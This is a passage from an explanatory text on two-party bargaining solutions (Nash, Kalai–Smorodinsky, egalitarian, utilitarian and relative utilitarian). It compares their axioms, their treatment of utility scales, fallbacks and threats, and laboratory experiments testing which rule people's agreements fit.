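Nash's rule fails the first of these axioms. If A and B must choose one of the four deals outright, the rule selects (40, 48), but if they can use lotteries, it selects (50, 40) instead. Lotteries also change the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, since the largest fraction of their ideal payoffs that both parties can get rises from 44 per cent to 61 per cent. Relative utilitarianism selects (40, 48) with or without lotteries.

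The other four axioms are closer to those of Nash and of Kalai and Smorodinsky. Peitler keeps efficiency and scale invariance. He requires independence of irrelevant alternatives only when the ideal point stays the same, a condition that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both satisfy. He also weakens symmetry. In a symmetric problem, the set of chosen agreements must be symmetric, but the parties need not get equal payoffs in each agreement.

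He proves that relative utilitarianism is the only solution with all six properties. For A and B, the proof first rescales both ideal payoffs to 1, so that (40, 48) becomes (0.44, 0.80), with a sum of 1.24. It then uses a different problem, in which the parties can choose only (1, 0.24), (0.24, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or no deal. Efficiency and weak symmetry require the solution to select both (1, 0.24) and (0.24, 1). When lotteries are allowed, the two rationality axioms require the solution to keep these agreements and add every point on the line between them. All of these points have a sum of 1.24, and efficiency excludes all other points. The rescaled polygon of A and B fits inside this larger set, has the same ideal point and touches the line only at (0.44, 0.80). The weak form of independence therefore requires the solution to be that point, which is (40, 48) in the original units.

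The proof resembles Nash's, but Peitler's symmetry axiom is weaker and admits every point on the line, whereas Nash's admits only the midpoint. Someone who thinks equal parties should get equal payoffs will object at this step. Under Peitler's solution, if two people divide 100 units, giving everything to one of them is no worse than an even split. Peitler would allow a coin toss to break such ties, but only after the main principles have determined which agreements are best.

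When utilities have a common unit, Peitler drops scale invariance, requires independence in full and obtains the plain utilitarian solution. Suppose one person would pay 100 dollars for an item and another would pay 50. Relative utilitarianism ranks both allocations equally because getting the item is each person's best outcome, while maximising the plain sum gives it to the first person.

He also designed a game for an arbitrator who does not know the parties' utilities, though the parties must know each other's. Each party proposes an agreement and claims what percentage of its ideal payoff each side would get. If the proposals are identical, that agreement takes effect. If they differ, the arbitrator takes the one with the higher total percentage and lets each party either accept it or choose a lottery that gives that party its best outcome with a probability equal to the percentage claimed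 for it. Suppose both were going to propose (40, 48), with claims of 44 and 80 per cent, but A switches to (80, 16). The true percentages for (80, 16) total 116, so A must overstate at least one of them to beat 124. B will then reject the proposal and take the lottery, and A gets nothing. Peitler shows that every subgame-perfect equilibrium leads to a relative utilitarian agreement, provided that at least one such agreement makes both parties strictly better off.

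The main weakness of Peitler's position is that the arbitrator's preference can change between problems. When the law caps A's payoff at 60, the arbitrator switches from preferring (40, 48) to preferring (60, 32), although both were available all along. Peitler's reason is that the parties' utilities can be compared only relative to each party's best possible outcome, so removing one party's best outcome changes how the group sees the rest. Kalai and Smorodinsky could give the same reply. But the reversal is awkward for a theory of rational arbitration, since we would normally call a person irrational for reversing a preference in this way.

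Peitler holds that an arbitrator owes the parties equal consideration, which need not give them equal expected payoffs. He tests this on the indivisible item he used against Nash's rule. Neither of the two possible recipients cares about procedures, and the arbitrator is unbiased and does not know who is who. A device destroys the item with probability c and otherwise gives it to one of them by a fair toss. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules rank the device above an outright award for any c below 1, even if each person has only a half per cent chance of getting the item. Under relative utilitarianism, the device is worse than an outright award whenever c is above 0.

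Few people would want to destroy the item 99 times out of 100, and the example counts against both rules. But it is persuasive partly because the arbitrator's ignorance makes an outright award look like a coin toss to the two people. If they know in advance who will receive the item, the other person gains nothing from the award and has no reason to prefer it to even a half per cent chance of getting the item.

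## Where the four solutions part

The four rules disagree mainly about whether one party's gain can be measured against the other's and whether a party's fallback should affect what it gets. We can see how much the units matter by doubling all of B's utility numbers, applying each rule, and converting the result back into the old units. We can see how much the fallback matters by supposing that A would get 20 without a deal instead of 0.

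| Rule | Original problem | B's numbers doubled | A's fallback raised to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (50, 40) | (50, 40) | (60, 32) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (54.5, 36.4) | (54.5, 36.4) | (60.7, 31.4) |
| Egalitarian | (44.4, 44.4) | (61.5, 30.8) | (55.6, 35.6) |
| Utilitarian | (80, 16) | (40, 48) | (80, 16) |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky agreements respond only to the fallback and the utilitarian agreement only to the units. The egalitarian agreement responds to both.

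### Whether utilities can be compared

B would make the same choices between lotteries under either scale, so nobody could tell from B's behaviour which scale is right. Yet switching scales gives B nearly 14 units less under the egalitarian rule and 32 more under the utilitarian rule. This is the main argument against comparing utilities between people. Pivato remarks that, strictly speaking, the utilitarian rule is not well defined if utilities come only from choices between lotteries.

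The two rules also change B's share in opposite directions when there is evidence that B feels gains more keenly than A does. If each of B's units counts double, B needs fewer of them to match A's gain, so the egalitarian rule gives B less. The utilitarian rule gives B more, because B's units now add more to the total.

The argument for comparing different people's utilities is that fairness seems to require it. Without a common scale, "equal gains" and "the greatest total" mean nothing. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reports that many people think such comparisons cannot sensibly be made at all. He agrees with Harsanyi and others that, if this were true, rational ethics would have little or no content.

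Suppose A's 90 units stand for keeping a home and B's 60 for a slightly better lunch. If their attitudes to lotteries are unchanged, Nash's rule still selects (50, 40), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule still gives each party 61 per cent of its best payoff. Most people would say that an arbitrator who ignored the difference between a home and a lunch had missed the most important fact in the case. We often make such comparisons between people, for example when we ask which friend would most enjoy a spare concert ticket.

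Everyday comparisons are rough but sometimes good enough. If we overstate B's units by 10 per cent, the utilitarian solution stays at (80, 16) and the egalitarian one moves only to (46.8, 42.6). At 25 per cent, (80, 16) and (40, 48) tie under the utilitarian rule, and beyond that the solution switches to (40, 48). An arbitrator using this rule would need to be confident that the error was below 25 per cent.

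Some theorists propose the smallest difference a person can notice as a natural unit of utility. This would fix each person's scale almost completely. But the unit would still need a moral defence, because a wine taster who can tell apart twice as many wines as a friend probably does not have a different claim to the bottle.

Money is a more practical unit because both parties can see it and hand it over. Suppose A's and B's utilities are amounts of money and either can pay the other. They can sign (80, 16), the deal with the largest total, and A can pay B 32, which leaves each with 48. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* notes that with transferable payoffs, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all give equal gains, and the utilitarian rule selects the same deal. Money therefore removes most of the disagreement between the rules if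 the parties actually make the payment and a dollar is worth the same to both.

Both conditions often fail. Economists commonly count a change as an improvement if the winners gain more money than the losers lose, since the winners could compensate the losers. The economist Friedman points out in *Utility* that this compensation usually stays hypothetical, so some people do lose. Calling the change good then requires comparing the winners' and losers' utilities. The test seems to avoid this comparison but, in Friedman's words, "just makes the fact less obvious".

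The parties could instead agree on a unit, such as tonnes of fish or hours of work. This gives "equal" and "total" a clear meaning, but only as amounts of fish or work, and a tonne of fish may matter more to a village than to a shipping company. The parties also have opposite interests in the choice of unit. Under the egalitarian rule, A would get 17 units more if both accepted the doubled scale, so a dispute about the agreement can turn into a dispute about the unit.

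The parties could use a formula to set the unit of utility, as in relative utilitarianism, where each party's utility runs from 0 to 1. The blog post *Gains from trade* objects to such formulas with the example of a slug, which may own one leaf, meeting a republic that spans a galaxy. If both utilities get equal weight, a sizeable fraction of the galaxy's production goes towards satisfying the slug, even though the republic's preferences combine those of countless individuals.

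In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) studies how agents in distant parts of the universe, who cannot communicate, might settle on a compromise between their goals. One proposal is that they all maximise the sum of their utilities after a formula has put these on a common scale. Treutlein argues against it because it can leave some agents worse off than they would be without a compromise. He prefers a bargaining solution and thinks Nash's could serve as a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for each agent to expect the others to choose it.

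Scale invariance is much easier to justify for parties who have no shared unit and only want terms both can accept than for an arbitrator who knows what is at stake for each of them. The arbitrator may compare the stakes wrongly, but refusing to compare them also has a drawback, since it treats the home and the lunch alike.

### Whether the fallback deserves weight

When A's fallback rises from 0 to 20, A's payoff rises by 10 under Nash's rule, by 6 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and by 11 under the egalitarian rule, even though A never uses the fallback and the available deals have not changed. The increase is largest under the egalitarian rule because it gives A the full 20 and equalises only the parties' gains above their fallbacks.

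In 1955 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite applied a rule of this kind, though not one of the four, to a quarrel between two musicians. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet, and each would like to play undisturbed. If they fail to agree, both may play at once. Matthew prefers this noise to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Matthew therefore has less to fear from a failure to agree, and Braithwaite's method gave him about 60 per cent of the evenings.

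John Rawls objected to Braithwaite's reasoning. He changed the example so that Matthew plays jazz drums, Luke plays violin sonatas, and Matthew does not care whether Luke plays. By Braithwaite's reasoning, it would then be fair for Matthew to play as often as he likes. Rawls accepted that game theory might describe how rational egoists behave, but denied that a person's power to threaten can settle what is fair. In his view, people have to commit to principles in advance, and cannot start from the preferences and positions they happen to have in a particular case. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1970. Workers who would starve without a job may accept miserable wages, and a bargaining rule may predict this correctly, but that does not make the wages a desirable outcome.

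The usual reply is that no party will accept less than its fallback, so B would refuse the utilitarian agreement if B could get 20 alone. Some contractarians go further and argue that if morality exists for mutual advantage, it has to reflect the parties' bargaining power, because otherwise the powerful would have no reason to take part.

This reply is correct, but it shows only that A must get at least 20, and all four original agreements already give A more than twice that. The need for consent does not justify the further effect that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt mention, strengthening a party with little to gain. An arbitrator who treated A's fallback purely as a minimum would have no reason to move from (50, 40) to (60, 32).

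Ray and Vohra (2024) make the same separation formally when they extend Nash's solution to groups whose members can form coalitions. Like Nash, they subtract each member's disagreement payoff before multiplying the gains, but they use what a coalition could get alone only as a constraint on the agreement. They derive this difference from a new axiom about what should happen when the possibilities expand.

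In strategic models also, a fallback does not always raise a party's payoff. Suppose that in the alternating-offers game each refusal carries a small risk of a breakdown that would leave A with 20. The parties then agree near (60, 32). If there is no such risk, and A gets the 20 only by choosing to leave, A's threat to leave is not credible, because A can expect about 50 by staying. The agreement then remains near (50, 40).

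A better argument for giving weight to the fallback is that A may be entitled to it. If A could earn 20 in its own workshop, the agreement does not create those 20 units, and B has no obvious claim to a share of them. On this view, a bargaining rule should divide only what the parties produce together. The argument is persuasive for the workshop but not for 20 units that A could get by stealing from B, so it depends on a prior judgement about what A is entitled to. Gauthier accepted this, and would not let bargainers start from advantages they had gained by coercing each other.

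Rules that give weight to the fallback also encourage waste. Under Nash's rule, A would spend up to 10 units to raise its fallback to 20, although the money buys nothing that either party will use. B has a similar incentive, and the two can spend much of the surplus preparing for a disagreement that never happens. Only the utilitarian rule, which ignores fallbacks, removes this incentive entirely.

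Another option is to replace the real disagreement point with a fairer one. For bargaining between moral theories, one option Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest is a lottery over which theory gets to decide. For A and B, a fair coin toss between (90, 0) and (0, 60) has expected payoffs of (45, 30). If we use this as the disagreement point, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both select (53.8, 37), and the egalitarian rule selects (52.8, 37.8). The three rules give nearly the same result because there is little left to gain beyond (45, 30), so much of the dispute is now about which disagreement point to use.

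### Nash's model of threats

In the paper that introduced the demand game, Nash also allowed the parties to influence their disagreement payoffs. Each party first announces a threat, an action it must carry out if the talks fail. The parties then play the demand game, with the payoffs from the two threats as the disagreement point. As before, a little uncertainty about the frontier leads them to the Nash solution, so each party chooses its threat based on how it will shift that solution.

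Suppose A can threaten a lawsuit that would leave A worse off by 10 units and B by 24, while B can threaten a boycott that would leave A worse off by 16 units and B by 8.

| Threats | Payoffs if the talks fail | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | (50, 40) |
| Lawsuit only | (−10, −24) | (60, 32) |
| Boycott only | (−16, −8) | (47, 42.4) |
| Both | (−26, −32) | (57, 34.4) |

A does 10 units better by threatening the lawsuit, whatever B does, and B does 2.4 units better by threatening the boycott, whatever A does. Both therefore make their threats, agree on (57, 34.4), and carry out neither threat. The threat of the lawsuit alone would have the same effect on the agreement as a fallback of 20, although carrying it out would leave A worse off than doing nothing.

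The size of these shifts depends on how payoffs trade off along the frontier. On its middle stretch, B loses 0.8 units for each unit A gains. The lawsuit would reduce A's payoff by 10 units, equivalent to 8 of B's, and B's payoff by 24. The difference is 16, and B's payoff in the agreement falls by half of that. A threat benefits the party making it whenever it would hurt the other party more, at this rate of exchange.

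Since the agreement always lies on the frontier, a threat that helps one party must hurt the other. The parties' interests are therefore directly opposed when they choose threats, even though both benefit from reaching a deal. The blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes a version for larger groups, in which two opposing coalitions each try to maximise their own utility minus the other's, and looks for solutions that depend less on such threats.

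The model's weak point is its assumption that A must carry out its threat to sue. A would lose 10 units by suing if the talks failed, so B has good reason to doubt the threat. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) replaced the demand game with alternating offers and a risk of breakdown, and also studied a version in which threats are not binding. Their results differed from those of the standard models, and they could recover the original results only by adding assumptions, which they concluded were already implicit in the standard analysis.

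In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) give the theory a firmer basis by formalising a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue about how to select an equilibrium in his game. They then apply similar reasoning to parties who interact indefinitely and can sign contracts, where enforcing a threat is much less of a problem.

A better foundation for the prediction does not make the predicted agreement fairer. If anything, it makes Rawls's complaint more pressing, because the parties in the model gain from their ability to do damage. Treutlein shows that the Nash solution with threats can even give a party less than it would get without bargaining, in an equilibrium where everyone pursues their own goals.

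One could try to count only fallbacks that do not harm the other side. *Gains from trade* proposes that a threat, unlike an offer, makes the other party worse off than the default, or status quo. By this test, income from A's own workshop would count and the lawsuit would not. The test is hard to apply when the parties dispute the default itself. Luke might say that silence is the default in a shared building, while Matthew might say that everyone may play when they like.

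### How the rules are related

Despite these differences, three of the four rules belong to one family. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gains of A and B, and let r be a number that is 0 or more. Each member of the family selects the agreement that maximises

(g₁^(1−r) + g₂^(1−r)) / (1 − r).

At r = 0 the formula is the sum of the gains, so the rule is utilitarian. At r = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so log g₁ + log g₂ replaces it. Maximizing that sum also maximizes the product of the gains, which gives the Nash solution. As r grows without limit, the rule depends more and more on the smaller gain and becomes egalitarian in the limit.

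Economists call r the degree of inequality aversion. If B has gained half as much as A, one more unit for B counts 2^r times as much as one more unit for A.

| r | Value of a unit for a party with half the other's gain | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | (80, 16) |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | (55.6, 35.6) |
| 1 | 2 | (50, 40) |
| 2 | 4 | (47.2, 42.2) |
| No limit | No limit | (44.4, 44.4) |

Nash's rule, r = 1, is the only one in this family for which the units do not matter. Doubling B's numbers multiplies B's term in the formula by 2^(1−r), which changes the balance between the parties unless r = 1, where doubling only adds a constant. Someone who chooses a value of r because of how much they care about the worse-off party is relying on a common unit, and at r = 1 that unit has no effect on the result. This is a reason not to see Nash's rule as a moderate compromise between total welfare and equality,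 even though it lies between them in the family.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is not in the family because it depends on each party's best possible payoff, which the family's formula does not include. In the original problem, it selects the same agreement as the family does when r is about 0.55. If the parties can also sign a deal worth (100, 0), the matching r is about 0.44. If a law caps A's payoff at 60, no finite r matches because the rule then selects equal payoffs.

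In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* (1967), Lloyd Shapley found another connection between the rules. He distinguished two purposes for which bargainers compare utilities, efficiency (the largest total payoff) and equity (a fair division of the profit). He proposed that an outcome is acceptable only if some rescaling of the parties' utilities makes it both efficient and equitable. With two parties, the Nash solution is the outcome that passes this test.

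To check this for A and B, we multiply A's payoffs by 1/50 and B's by 1/40. The Nash solution of (50, 40) becomes (1, 1), so the gains are equal. Along the middle stretch of the frontier, the rescaled total is

x/50 + 0.8(100 − x)/40 = x/50 + 2 − x/50 = 2.

The total is lower everywhere outside the middle stretch, and is only 1.5 at (0, 60) and 1.8 at (90, 0). The point (50, 40) therefore also has the largest total, tied with the other points on the middle stretch.

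No other agreement passes this test. For example, to make the gains equal at (80, 16), each of B's units must count five times as much as each of A's. Taking one unit from A would then subtract 1 from the total and add 0.8 × 5 = 4 on B's side, so (80, 16) does not have the largest total. (40, 48) also fails, because once the gains there are made equal, the total would rise if A got more.

With two parties, the Nash solution therefore always lies between the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions or coincides with one of them, whatever units we use. In the original units, the Nash solution (50, 40) lies between the egalitarian solution (44.4, 44.4) and the utilitarian solution (80, 16). Doubling B's numbers moves the egalitarian solution to (61.5, 30.8) and the utilitarian solution to (40, 48), so they switch sides, but (50, 40) is still between them. Rachmilevitch (2023), in *The Nash bargaining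 solution*, cites a similar result by X. Cao for utilities that run from 0 to 1, where the Nash solution lies between the relative utilitarian solution, here (40, 48), and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, here (54.5, 36.4).

Rachmilevitch also asks whether the Nash solution is closer to the egalitarian or the utilitarian solution. For two people dividing a pie of size 1, he defines a midpoint between those two solutions. At the Nash division, a little more pie would raise both people's utilities at the same proportional rate. The Nash division is on the utilitarian side of the midpoint if that rate is below 1 and on the egalitarian side if it is above 1. But the answer depends partly on the unit used to measure the pie. If we used percentage points, the rate would be a hundred times smaller, and a case that counted as egalitarian could become utilitarian.

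With three parties, a party's Nash payoff need not lie between its utilitarian and egalitarian payoffs. In an example adapted from Rachmilevitch, three people divide a pie that is worth 60 to the first, 30 to the second and 12 to the third, and each person's payoff is proportional to their share. The utilitarian solution gives the whole pie to the first person, for payoffs of (60, 0, 0). The egalitarian solution gives (7.5, 7.5, 7.5). The Nash solution gives each person a third of the pie, for payoffs of (20, 10, 4), so the second person gets more than under either the utilitarian or the egalitarian solution.

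Shapley's result does not solve the problem of interpersonal comparison, because the weights come from the bargaining problem and not from any knowledge of the parties' welfare. *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights* explains that Shapley saw the weights as rates of transfer between the parties' utilities, like exchange rates between currencies. In the example, 40 of B's units exchange for 50 of A's. If A and B swap positions, the rate is reversed, although each party's capacity to benefit is unchanged. In *Utility comparison and the theory of games* (reprinted 2009), Shapley accepted that most people regard comparability as an unsound basis for a theory of group behaviour, but he thought it had a proper place as a derived concept. Negotiators can use the weights to see at what rate they can trade, but an arbitrator cannot use them to judge whether B needs the money more.

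### The rules and their axioms

The table below covers two-party problems and sets aside ties under the utilitarian rule. Two entries need explanation. The egalitarian rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives because the largest equal gains in a set are still the largest after other agreements disappear. The utilitarian rule violates even individual monotonicity. Suppose A and B can choose only among deals worth (0, 60), (80, 16) and (90, 0), and then discover one worth (40, 59). B's ideal payoff is still 60, but the solution moves from (80, 16) to (40, 59), and A loses half its payoff.

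| Axiom | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian | Utilitarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency | Yes | Yes | Weak form only | Yes |
| Individual rationality | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Symmetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale invariance | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Yes | Only if the ideal point stays the same | Yes | Yes |
| Individual monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | No |
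| Strong monotonicity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Step-by-step negotiation | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Linearity (same expected result before and after an uncertainty resolves) | No | No | No | Yes |

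## How experiments test which solution people's agreements fit

An even split of money fits all four rules, so an experiment that compares them needs a problem where they lead to different agreements. The experimenter has to know what each possible agreement is worth to each party and what each party gets without one. The frontier must also be lopsided, as it is for A and B.

### Measuring distances and testing axioms

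One method is to let many pairs bargain over the same problem and measure how far their agreements lie from each rule's point. This takes a lot of data if the points are close together. For A and B, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A only about 4.5 units more than the Nash solution does. Suppose that A's payoff varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 10 units. The number of negotiations needed to tell the two rules apart is then about

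n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 10 / 4.55)² ≈ 38.

The 1.96 keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting Nash's rule at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of rejecting it if the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is correct. With a standard deviation of 20, the experimenter would need about 150 negotiations. The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules are much easier to tell apart because their solutions differ by 10 units for A. With a standard deviation of 10, about 8 negotiations are enough to separate them.

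The other method is to test the axioms one at a time. The experimenter changes the problem, for example by doubling the value of one party's payoffs, removing agreements that nobody chose or adding new ones, and checks whether the outcome responds as the axiom requires. This lets the experimenter pick a change for which the rules predict clearly different outcomes. For example, about 16 negotiations with A's payoff capped at 60 and 16 without the cap would usually reveal the 10-unit drop that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts and Nash's rule does not.

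With either method, experimenters have to fix the weights before they test the weighted Nash rule. Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025), in *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, estimated them in a separate set of negotiations. Buyers and sellers bargained over how much of a good the seller would produce and how much the buyer would pay. When buyers had enough money, the two sides had equal weights, according to the working paper of the same title. The experimenters then restricted the buyers' money, because the Nash and proportional solutions predict different trades when buyers are short of it.

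### Changing the value of one party's payoffs

Nydegger and Owen's *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974) reports one of the simplest tests of the axioms. Thirty pairs of male students sat face to face, and each pair negotiated once. Ten pairs divided a dollar, and all of them split it evenly. Another ten did so under a rule that one member of each pair could receive at most 60 cents, and they all split it evenly too.

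The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth 2 cents to one student and 1 cent to the other. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules both predict 30 chips each, because scale invariance requires the same division as if the chips were worth the same to both students. The utilitarian rule would give all 60 chips to the student for whom they were worth 2 cents. All ten pairs instead gave that student 20 chips and the other 40, so that each earned 40 cents. Only the egalitarian rule, applied to money, fits all 30 agreements.

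The rules apply to utilities, which need not be proportional to money. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a method for handling this problem that they had used in a 1979 experiment. Each party has a large prize and a small prize, and the parties bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Someone who gets 40 tickets has a 40 per cent chance of winning their large prize and otherwise receives their small one. If the parties fail to agree, both receive their small prizes.

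On a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale that runs from 0 for the small prize to 100 for the large one, 40 tickets are worth 40, however cautious the person is. Changing the prizes changes only the scale, so any scale-invariant rule recommends the same division of the tickets.

In the 1979 experiment, the parties bargained anonymously through computer terminals, and the small prizes were zero. When both large prizes were 1 dollar, the parties received the same number of tickets on average. The experimenters then changed the large prizes to 1.25 dollars for one party and 3.75 for the other. When each party knew only its own prize, the division stayed close to equal. When both knew both prizes, the party with the smaller prize received 35 more tickets than the other on average. A gap of 50 tickets would have given them equal expected winnings.

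The standard deviation of the gap across pairs was 19 tickets, or about 10 tickets per party, so the figure of 10 in the sample-size calculation is realistic. Only 11 pairs had full information, but that was enough because scale invariance and equal winnings predict such different divisions.

Roth and Malouf's next experiment is evidence that scale invariance can fail even when people cannot compare their prizes. The parties divided chips that they could exchange for money. In some of the games, one party could receive up to 150 chips and the other up to 75, and each extra chip for the second party meant two fewer for the first. A scale-invariant rule that splits 100 chips evenly must give the parties 75 and 37.5 chips in these games. But parties who knew only what their own chips were worth usually took 50 each. They seem to have equalised the number of chips because it was the one quantity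 that both could see.

When one party's chips were worth three times as much as the other's and both parties knew it, agreements moved towards an equal division of the money. Of the 41 efficient agreements in these games, 37 lay between an equal division of the chips and an equal division of the money. In Nydegger and Owen's experiment, people who met face to face divided the money equally. Roth and Malouf suggest anonymity as one possible reason for the difference.

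Having people bargain over lottery tickets controls for risk aversion but not for concern for others. If I care how much you win, my utility depends on your prize as well as on my tickets. A defender of Nash's rule can therefore say that scale invariance holds for people's true utilities and fails only when tickets are used to measure them. This defense preserves the axiom, but the rule then has little predictive value until someone measures how much each party cares about the other.

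### How much people will pay for equality

In these experiments, bargainers could usually get equal amounts of money if they accepted a somewhat smaller total. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, systematically varied how much smaller that total was. They recruited 112 people in Norwich, who bargained in changing pairs over 22 short menus of deals. For each menu, the pair could chat freely and had two minutes to agree on one deal. If they failed, they earned nothing.

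A typical menu contained (60, 60), (40, 120) and (120, 40), where 20 points were worth 1 pound. If the parties must pick one deal outright, the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules choose (60, 60) from this menu, while the Nash and utilitarian rules choose one of the unequal deals. Galeotti and colleagues also offered each menu without one of the unequal deals.

The menus can be compared by how much inequality aversion, r, a rule in the family must have to select the equal deal. The table gives this threshold for each menu, treating points as utilities, along with the percentage of pairs that chose equality.

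| Equal deal | Unequal deals | Value of r above which the family selects equality | Chose equality when both unequal deals were on offer | Chose equality when only one was on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 80) | 40 and 120 | 0 | 95% | 93% |
| (70, 70) | 40 and 120 | 0.9 | 83% | 91% |
| (60, 60) | 40 and 120 | 2 | 79% | 64% |
| (50, 50) | 40 and 70 | 2.5 | 71% | 61% |
| (50, 50) | 40 and 120 | 3.9 | 46% | 32% |
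| (50, 50) | 40 and 240 | 4.1 | 36% | 30% |

Pairs chose the equal deal less often as it required a higher r, with no sharp drop at any one value. Nash's rule, where r = 1, correctly predicts the top two rows but switches to the unequal deals too early. Most pairs still chose equality in the fourth row, where the equal deal requires an r of at least 2.5. At r = 2.5, an extra unit counts 5.7 times as much for a party that has gained half as much as the other. The egalitarian rule errs in the opposite direction by selecting the equal deal in every row.

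No single rule fits this pattern. Galeotti and colleagues show that both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules fit it more closely if some people are selfish, others dislike inequality and others care about the total payoff. This explanation is plausible, but it gives the theorist many more ways to fit the data.

People were much less willing to choose an equal deal when the unequal deals gave both parties at least as much. At most 9 per cent of pairs chose the equal deal from any such menu. Roth and Malouf found the same with lottery tickets. In one game, one party could receive up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and both could receive their maximum at once. The strict egalitarian solution is (30, 30), but 17 of 19 negotiations ended at (60, 30), as the lexicographic refinement of the egalitarian rule predicts.

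In another of their games, the parties could receive up to 90 tickets in total, and the second party at most 40. The refined egalitarian rule and Nash's rule both select (50, 40), and 10 of 19 negotiations ended there. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (62, 28), and no pair reached it.

The theory assumes that the parties can use lotteries. In the menu with (60, 60), a fair toss between the two unequal deals would have given each party an expected 80 points, and the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all select the toss if points are utilities. Some pairs made a similar choice by playing rock-paper-scissors over the chat, and almost all of them kept to the result although it was not binding. But such games occurred in only a quarter of the negotiations with two unequal deals, and 79 per cent of pairs settled for (60, 60) in this menu. Theorists who treat every lottery as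 an available agreement may therefore be including options that most bargainers do not consider.

### Removing agreements that nobody chose

In Nydegger and Owen's experiment, the students still split the money evenly when one of them could receive at most 60 cents. This agrees with independence of irrelevant alternatives and contradicts the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which would have given that student 37.5 cents and the other 62.5. Roth and Malouf's 1979 experiment had a similar result. With prizes of 1 dollar each, limiting one party to 60 tickets changed the average gap between the two parties by less than 2 tickets, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule predicts a gap of 25.

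Galeotti and colleagues call Nydegger and Owen's test weak, because an even split of a dollar is both equal and as large in total as any other agreement. In the menus Galeotti and colleagues used, the equal deal usually had a lower total. Independence requires a pair that would choose (50, 50) from a menu that also contains (40, 120) and (120, 40) to still choose it when (120, 40) is removed. But the share of pairs choosing it fell from 46 to 32 per cent. They explain the drop by arguing that an equal deal is more attractive when it is a compromise between two opposite extremes.

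This evidence does not rely on treating money as utility. People who care about equality or about each other should still make the same choice from the smaller menu, as long as the value they place on a deal does not depend on what else is available. But the effect is modest. On average, 40 per cent of pairs chose equality from the larger menus and 35 per cent from the smaller ones (p = 0.05). When the equal deal was (70, 70), pairs chose it more often from the smaller menu.

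Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found no such violation. They gave pairs of people in Paris and Tokyo five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens. Each hen laid one or two eggs, which the experimenters bought for real money, and each person would get a known number of hens if the pair didn't agree. In some of the 12 versions, a tax reduced one person's earnings above a certain level. When the tax affected only agreements that people rarely reached without it, it had no clear effect on their earnings.

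The two findings may be compatible. In the hen experiment, the tax made some unequal agreements less rewarding, but the equal one still lay between agreements that favoured either side. Removing (120, 40) from a three-deal menu turns equality from the middle option into one of the extremes. Independence thus seems to be a good approximation when the usual compromise is still a middle option after other options are lost, and a worse one otherwise.

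Navarro and Veszteg also tested monotonicity, using taxes that reduced earnings from the agreements people usually reached. The taxes lowered the taxed person's earnings by about 11 units and raised the other person's by about 10, where a unit was a euro cent in Paris and a yen in Tokyo. These changes are in the direction that individual monotonicity requires, although one of the two comparisons showed no average difference in Paris.

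### Which rule comes closest when fallbacks differ

The hen experiment supported efficiency and symmetry. About 86 per cent of the negotiations ended in an agreement, and 99 per cent of the agreements divided all 150 hens. When the two people had identical positions, 86 per cent of pairs in Paris and 93 per cent in Tokyo agreed on an equal division. The agreements again violated scale invariance. When one person's hens laid two eggs each, the other's laid one, and both had 30 hens to fall back on, the axiom required 75 hens each. The most common agreement gave 50 hens to the first person and 100 to the second, so that they had the same income.

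More surprisingly, some people accepted less than they could get by walking away, which violates individual rationality, a condition theorists usually take for granted. In five of the 12 versions, equal incomes would have left one person with less than this fallback. Equal incomes made up 32 per cent of agreements when they gave the favoured person 17 per cent less than the fallback, 19 per cent when they gave 44 per cent less, and none when they gave 62 per cent less. In most of the agreements that violated individual rationality, the less favoured person had opened by proposing equal incomes and then refused to take less.

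Negotiations often failed because the person with the lower fallback would not accept less than the other person. This refusal occurred in 64 per cent of the failures, even when the first offer was better than that person's fallback. None of the four rules predicts such failures, because each recommends an agreement whenever one can benefit both parties.

Navarro and Veszteg compared the agreements with six rules, but not with the utilitarian one. One of the six, equal division, equalises final payoffs instead of gains. Another, deal-me-out, also equalises final payoffs unless this would leave someone below their fallback, in which case that person gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest.

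| Rule | Average distance from the agreements | Share of agreements that match the rule exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal-me-out | 11.7 | 43% |
| Egalitarian | 15.2 | 24% |
| Nash | 17.3 | 28% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 17.3 | 13% |
| Equal division | 20.6 | 46% |
| Proportional to fallbacks | 23.0 | 19% |

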